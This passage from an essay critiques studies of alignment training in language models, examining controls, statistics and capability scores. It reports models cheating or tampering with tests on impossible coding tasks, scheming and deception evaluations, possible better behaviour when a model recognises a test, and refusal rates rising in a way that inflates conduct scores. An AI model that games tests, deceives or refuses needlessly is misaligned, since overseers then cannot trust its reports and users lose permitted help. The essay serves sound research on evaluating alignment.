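| Complete results | Counts for all 53, scores for fewer | Yes, for four tests |
| Skill absent from the training | Partly tested, by removing domains | No, the domains include maths, science and engineering |
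| Search for test questions | Not reported | Not reported |
| Same conversations with a neutral reward | Yes, on ten evaluations | No |
| Several training seeds | Not reported | Not reported |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | Yes | No |
| Second model family | No | No |
| Graders checked against people | Not reported | Unnecessary for most |

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't claim that the model gained a new skill, and they report none of the evidence such a claim would need.

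### The control runs

The controls are the best part of the study. The matched baseline rules out further training as the cause of the gains, but the trait model and the baseline still differed in both their conversations and their rewards.

To separate these two differences, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this control showed no significant improvement over the baseline, whereas the trait model improved significantly on seven. Few studies of preference tuning have a control this good. It serves the same purpose as a control with shuffled labels, and its results are strong evidence that the rewards mattered and not only the text of the conversations.

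The health-only experiment is less conclusive because it has no such control. The model received health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour, and the baseline received neither. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention in their blog post on the study that OpenAI's models trained on a lot of health data tend to do especially well on alignment and safety evaluations. Perhaps health conversations have this effect even with ordinary rewards. A run with health conversations and a reward for general helpfulness would test this.

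The size of the health-only effect also varied widely between tests. On programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, the score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent. On a general test of misaligned answers, the score rose from 84.0 to 87.7 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers write that the health result surprised them at first and partly inspired the study. They don't say whether the published run is the one that surprised them or a later repeat. A repeat would be better evidence.

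Another experiment lacks a matched baseline. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait model's score on the general misalignment test fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the trait rewards.

### The capability scores

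For capabilities, Jagadeesh and colleagues compare only the baseline and the main trait model, on four tests:

| Test | Baseline | Trait model | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
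| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

They conclude only that the training did no visible harm to capabilities. This is reasonable for science and software, but for instruction following the interval still allows a loss of 3.5 points, about a fifth of the baseline's score. The four tests also do not cover many abilities that could have got worse, such as writing or performance in other languages.

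The science and software gains would both remain significant after a Holm correction for four tests, but they may not be an alignment bonus. The trait conversations cover mathematics and formal reasoning, scientific research, and engineering work that includes debugging, and the criteria reward truthful answers in all of them. The training may therefore have targeted these skills in much the same way as UltraFeedback targets coding.

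The helpfulness control could have shown whether the trait rewards caused these gains, but the paper gives no capability scores for it. If that control also scored 76 on GPQA Diamond, the conversations would be the likely cause. The software gain may also come partly from a change in conduct, since a model that has stopped tampering with tests may fix more bugs. Reading a sample of the baseline's failures would help check this.

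GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. With one answer to each, the standard error of a score would be about 3 points, but the GPQA interval implies a standard error of 1.25 points for the difference. The researchers presumably averaged many answers per question. They don't state whether the interval also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it may describe accuracy on only these 198.

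None of the intervals accounts for variation between training runs. If retraining typically moved each model's score by more than about 1.4 points on GPQA or 2.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the gain on that test would no longer be significant. Reinforcement learning runs often vary by less than 2.4 points, so the SWE-Bench Pro gain is probably not due only to a lucky seed, but the paper gives no way to check. By the standard above, the team can report gains on two capability tests without claiming transfer.

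### How surprising are 44 improvements out of 53?

If the trait training had no effect, each evaluation would be as likely to rise as to fall. For 50 independent evaluations, the chance that 40 or more rise is

$$\frac{1}{2^{50}}\sum_{k=40}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\approx 0.000012,$$

or about 1 in 80,000. For 44 or more out of 53 it is about 1 in 1.6 million.

The evaluations aren't independent, because they all compare the same two trained models. If the baseline's training happened to go badly, the baseline will score worse on many evaluations at once. Several evaluations also measure nearly the same thing. For example, the charts for the health-only model include three versions of a test for cheating in code. If one language model grades several evaluations and gives cautious answers higher scores, a more cautious model will gain on all of them.

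In the extreme case where 50 evaluations carry no more information than five independent ones, the equivalent result is at least four rises out of five. That happens in six of the 32 equally likely outcomes, a 19 percent chance.

The true figure depends on how closely the chance differences move together. Suppose that they follow a bell curve and that every pair of evaluations has the same correlation:

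| Correlation between evaluations | Chance that 44 or more of 53 rise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | about 1% |
| 0.25 | about 7% |
| 0.5 | about 18% |

Even a weak correlation between evaluations makes the result thousands of times more likely to occur by chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.107 between 33 alignment evaluations across 13 OpenAI models. A correlation of that size would put the probability at about 1 percent. But that figure describes differences among finished models of different sizes and generations. Chance differences between two training runs from the same starting point could be more or less correlated across evaluations.

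The count is also less impressive if the researchers' own hypothesis is right. They suggest that a few general tendencies, such as honesty, drive the scores on many alignment evaluations, so the 44 improvements would partly be a few improvements counted many times. That would still be a valuable result, but not 44 separate confirmations.

After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the gains and three losses were statistically significant. These tests account for noise within each evaluation but not for variation between training runs, so gains from a lucky run would pass them too.

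There are still good reasons to doubt that luck explains the conduct gains. Some of the gains are far larger than the usual differences between runs. The study also describes three runs with trait rewards and two without, and those with trait rewards generally did better on the evaluations where they can be compared. By luck alone, all three would beat both of the others one time in ten, the smallest probability that ranking three runs against two can give. With four runs of each kind, the chance of a complete separation would be 1 in 70. We would therefore learn more from three more baselines and three more trait models than from another 50 evaluations.

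### Refusals, graders and real conversations

A model can do well on many conduct evaluations by refusing to answer. The trait model refused 23.9 percent of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether this explains the gains by comparing only the questions that both models answered. The trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. But seven of the 20 measure the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain works out to 6.1 points, which is still a clear improvement but little more than half the published average.

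For some evaluations, refusals may account for nearly all of the gain. On a test of scheming, the trait model's refusals rose from 27.3 to 37.4 percent, while its score on the questions both models answered rose by only 0.2 points. On a test of deception in the model's written reasoning, its score on the questions both models answered fell slightly. Most studies don't attempt this kind of comparison, but it is imperfect because it leaves out the questions that the trait model newly refuses, which may be the hardest ones.

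A language model classified answers as refusals, and the paper reports no check of its classifications against human judgements. Such checks are especially important for conduct, where there is often no single right answer. The result can also depend on how a behaviour is measured. On impossible coding tasks, the trait model scored 22 points higher than the baseline among questions that both answered. In a separate analysis of such tasks, the two models misbehaved almost equally often, in 49.7 and 47.3 percent of cases. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

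The choice of evaluations isn't clear either. The paper charts the main model's scores on 21 of the 53 evaluations and doesn't identify the three on which the model got significantly worse. Anyone deciding whether to use this kind of training would want to know which three.

Sixteen of the evaluations use data from real ChatGPT conversations, which makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better because of it. The trait model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. For the remaining 37 evaluations, the published averages imply a mean gain of 11.5 points. The effect therefore extends to realistic prompts but is much smaller there. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the model's awareness of being tested could still contribute, and that the evaluations may share underlying behaviours with the training data. They also call for tests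 on more model families.

### A related effect that faded with distance

In March 2026, three months before the beneficial-trait study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a negative result on another way to make models behave well. Tice and colleagues had found that models behaved better or worse after training on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. OpenAI tried this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training, on a model the size of its o4-mini.

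The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the right action, and a second on 230,000 in which it chooses the wrong one. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the copy trained on good examples ranked first and the copy trained on bad examples ranked last, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly further from those documents. On most of the seven chat evaluations, the copies trained on good and bad examples did about equally well. The three copies didn't differ significantly in their average scores on tests where the model acts as an agent, or in their general capabilities on GPQA Diamond and a set of programming competition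 problems.

The chat results show why an opposite control is useful. Both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the third copy on every chat evaluation, and much better on two. The bad examples worked about as well as the good ones, and better on one benchmark. If the researchers had trained only on the good examples, they could have concluded that good examples teach good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment, whether the examples are good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model.

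The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, and one changed what the model read while the other changed what it was rewarded for. OpenAI also tried only one collection of documents, and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But the gains from trait training also shrink with distance from the training data. The gains were 20.1 points on new conversations that tested the trained traits, 9.1 points on average across the 53 outside evaluations, and 3.6 points on the outside evaluations that used real conversations. These groups differ in other ways, so the decline may not be due to distance alone. Even so, a report of transfer should give separate results for tests near to and far from the training data, because a single average over all the evaluations hides the pattern.

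### A model paragraph

A team with good evidence for transfer in one model could report it as follows. The study and all its numbers are invented.

> We tuned Model A, which has 8 billion parameters, with DPO on 40,000 pairs of answers that labellers had compared only for harmfulness. We trained four copies with different seeds, and four controls on the same pairs with shuffled labels. Before training, we named GSM8K as our main test. We found no arithmetic problems among the tuning prompts, and searches by wording and by meaning found no GSM8K questions. We chose a prompt format for each model on separate practice questions. The tuned models averaged 63.1 percent and the controls 60.7, a difference of 2.4 points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 4.4, allowing for the choice of questions and for differences between training runs). The starting checkpoint scored 60.2. We ran 11 other tests and list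 every result in the appendix. After a Holm correction, the only significant change was a fall of 3.1 points on medical questions, mostly because of refusals. The same tuning left Model B, from another developer, 0.3 points above its controls on GSM8K (interval −1.7 to 2.3). We conclude that the harmlessness labels improved Model A's arithmetic scores. We do not claim that they would do so in other models, or that Model A can now solve problems it could not solve before.
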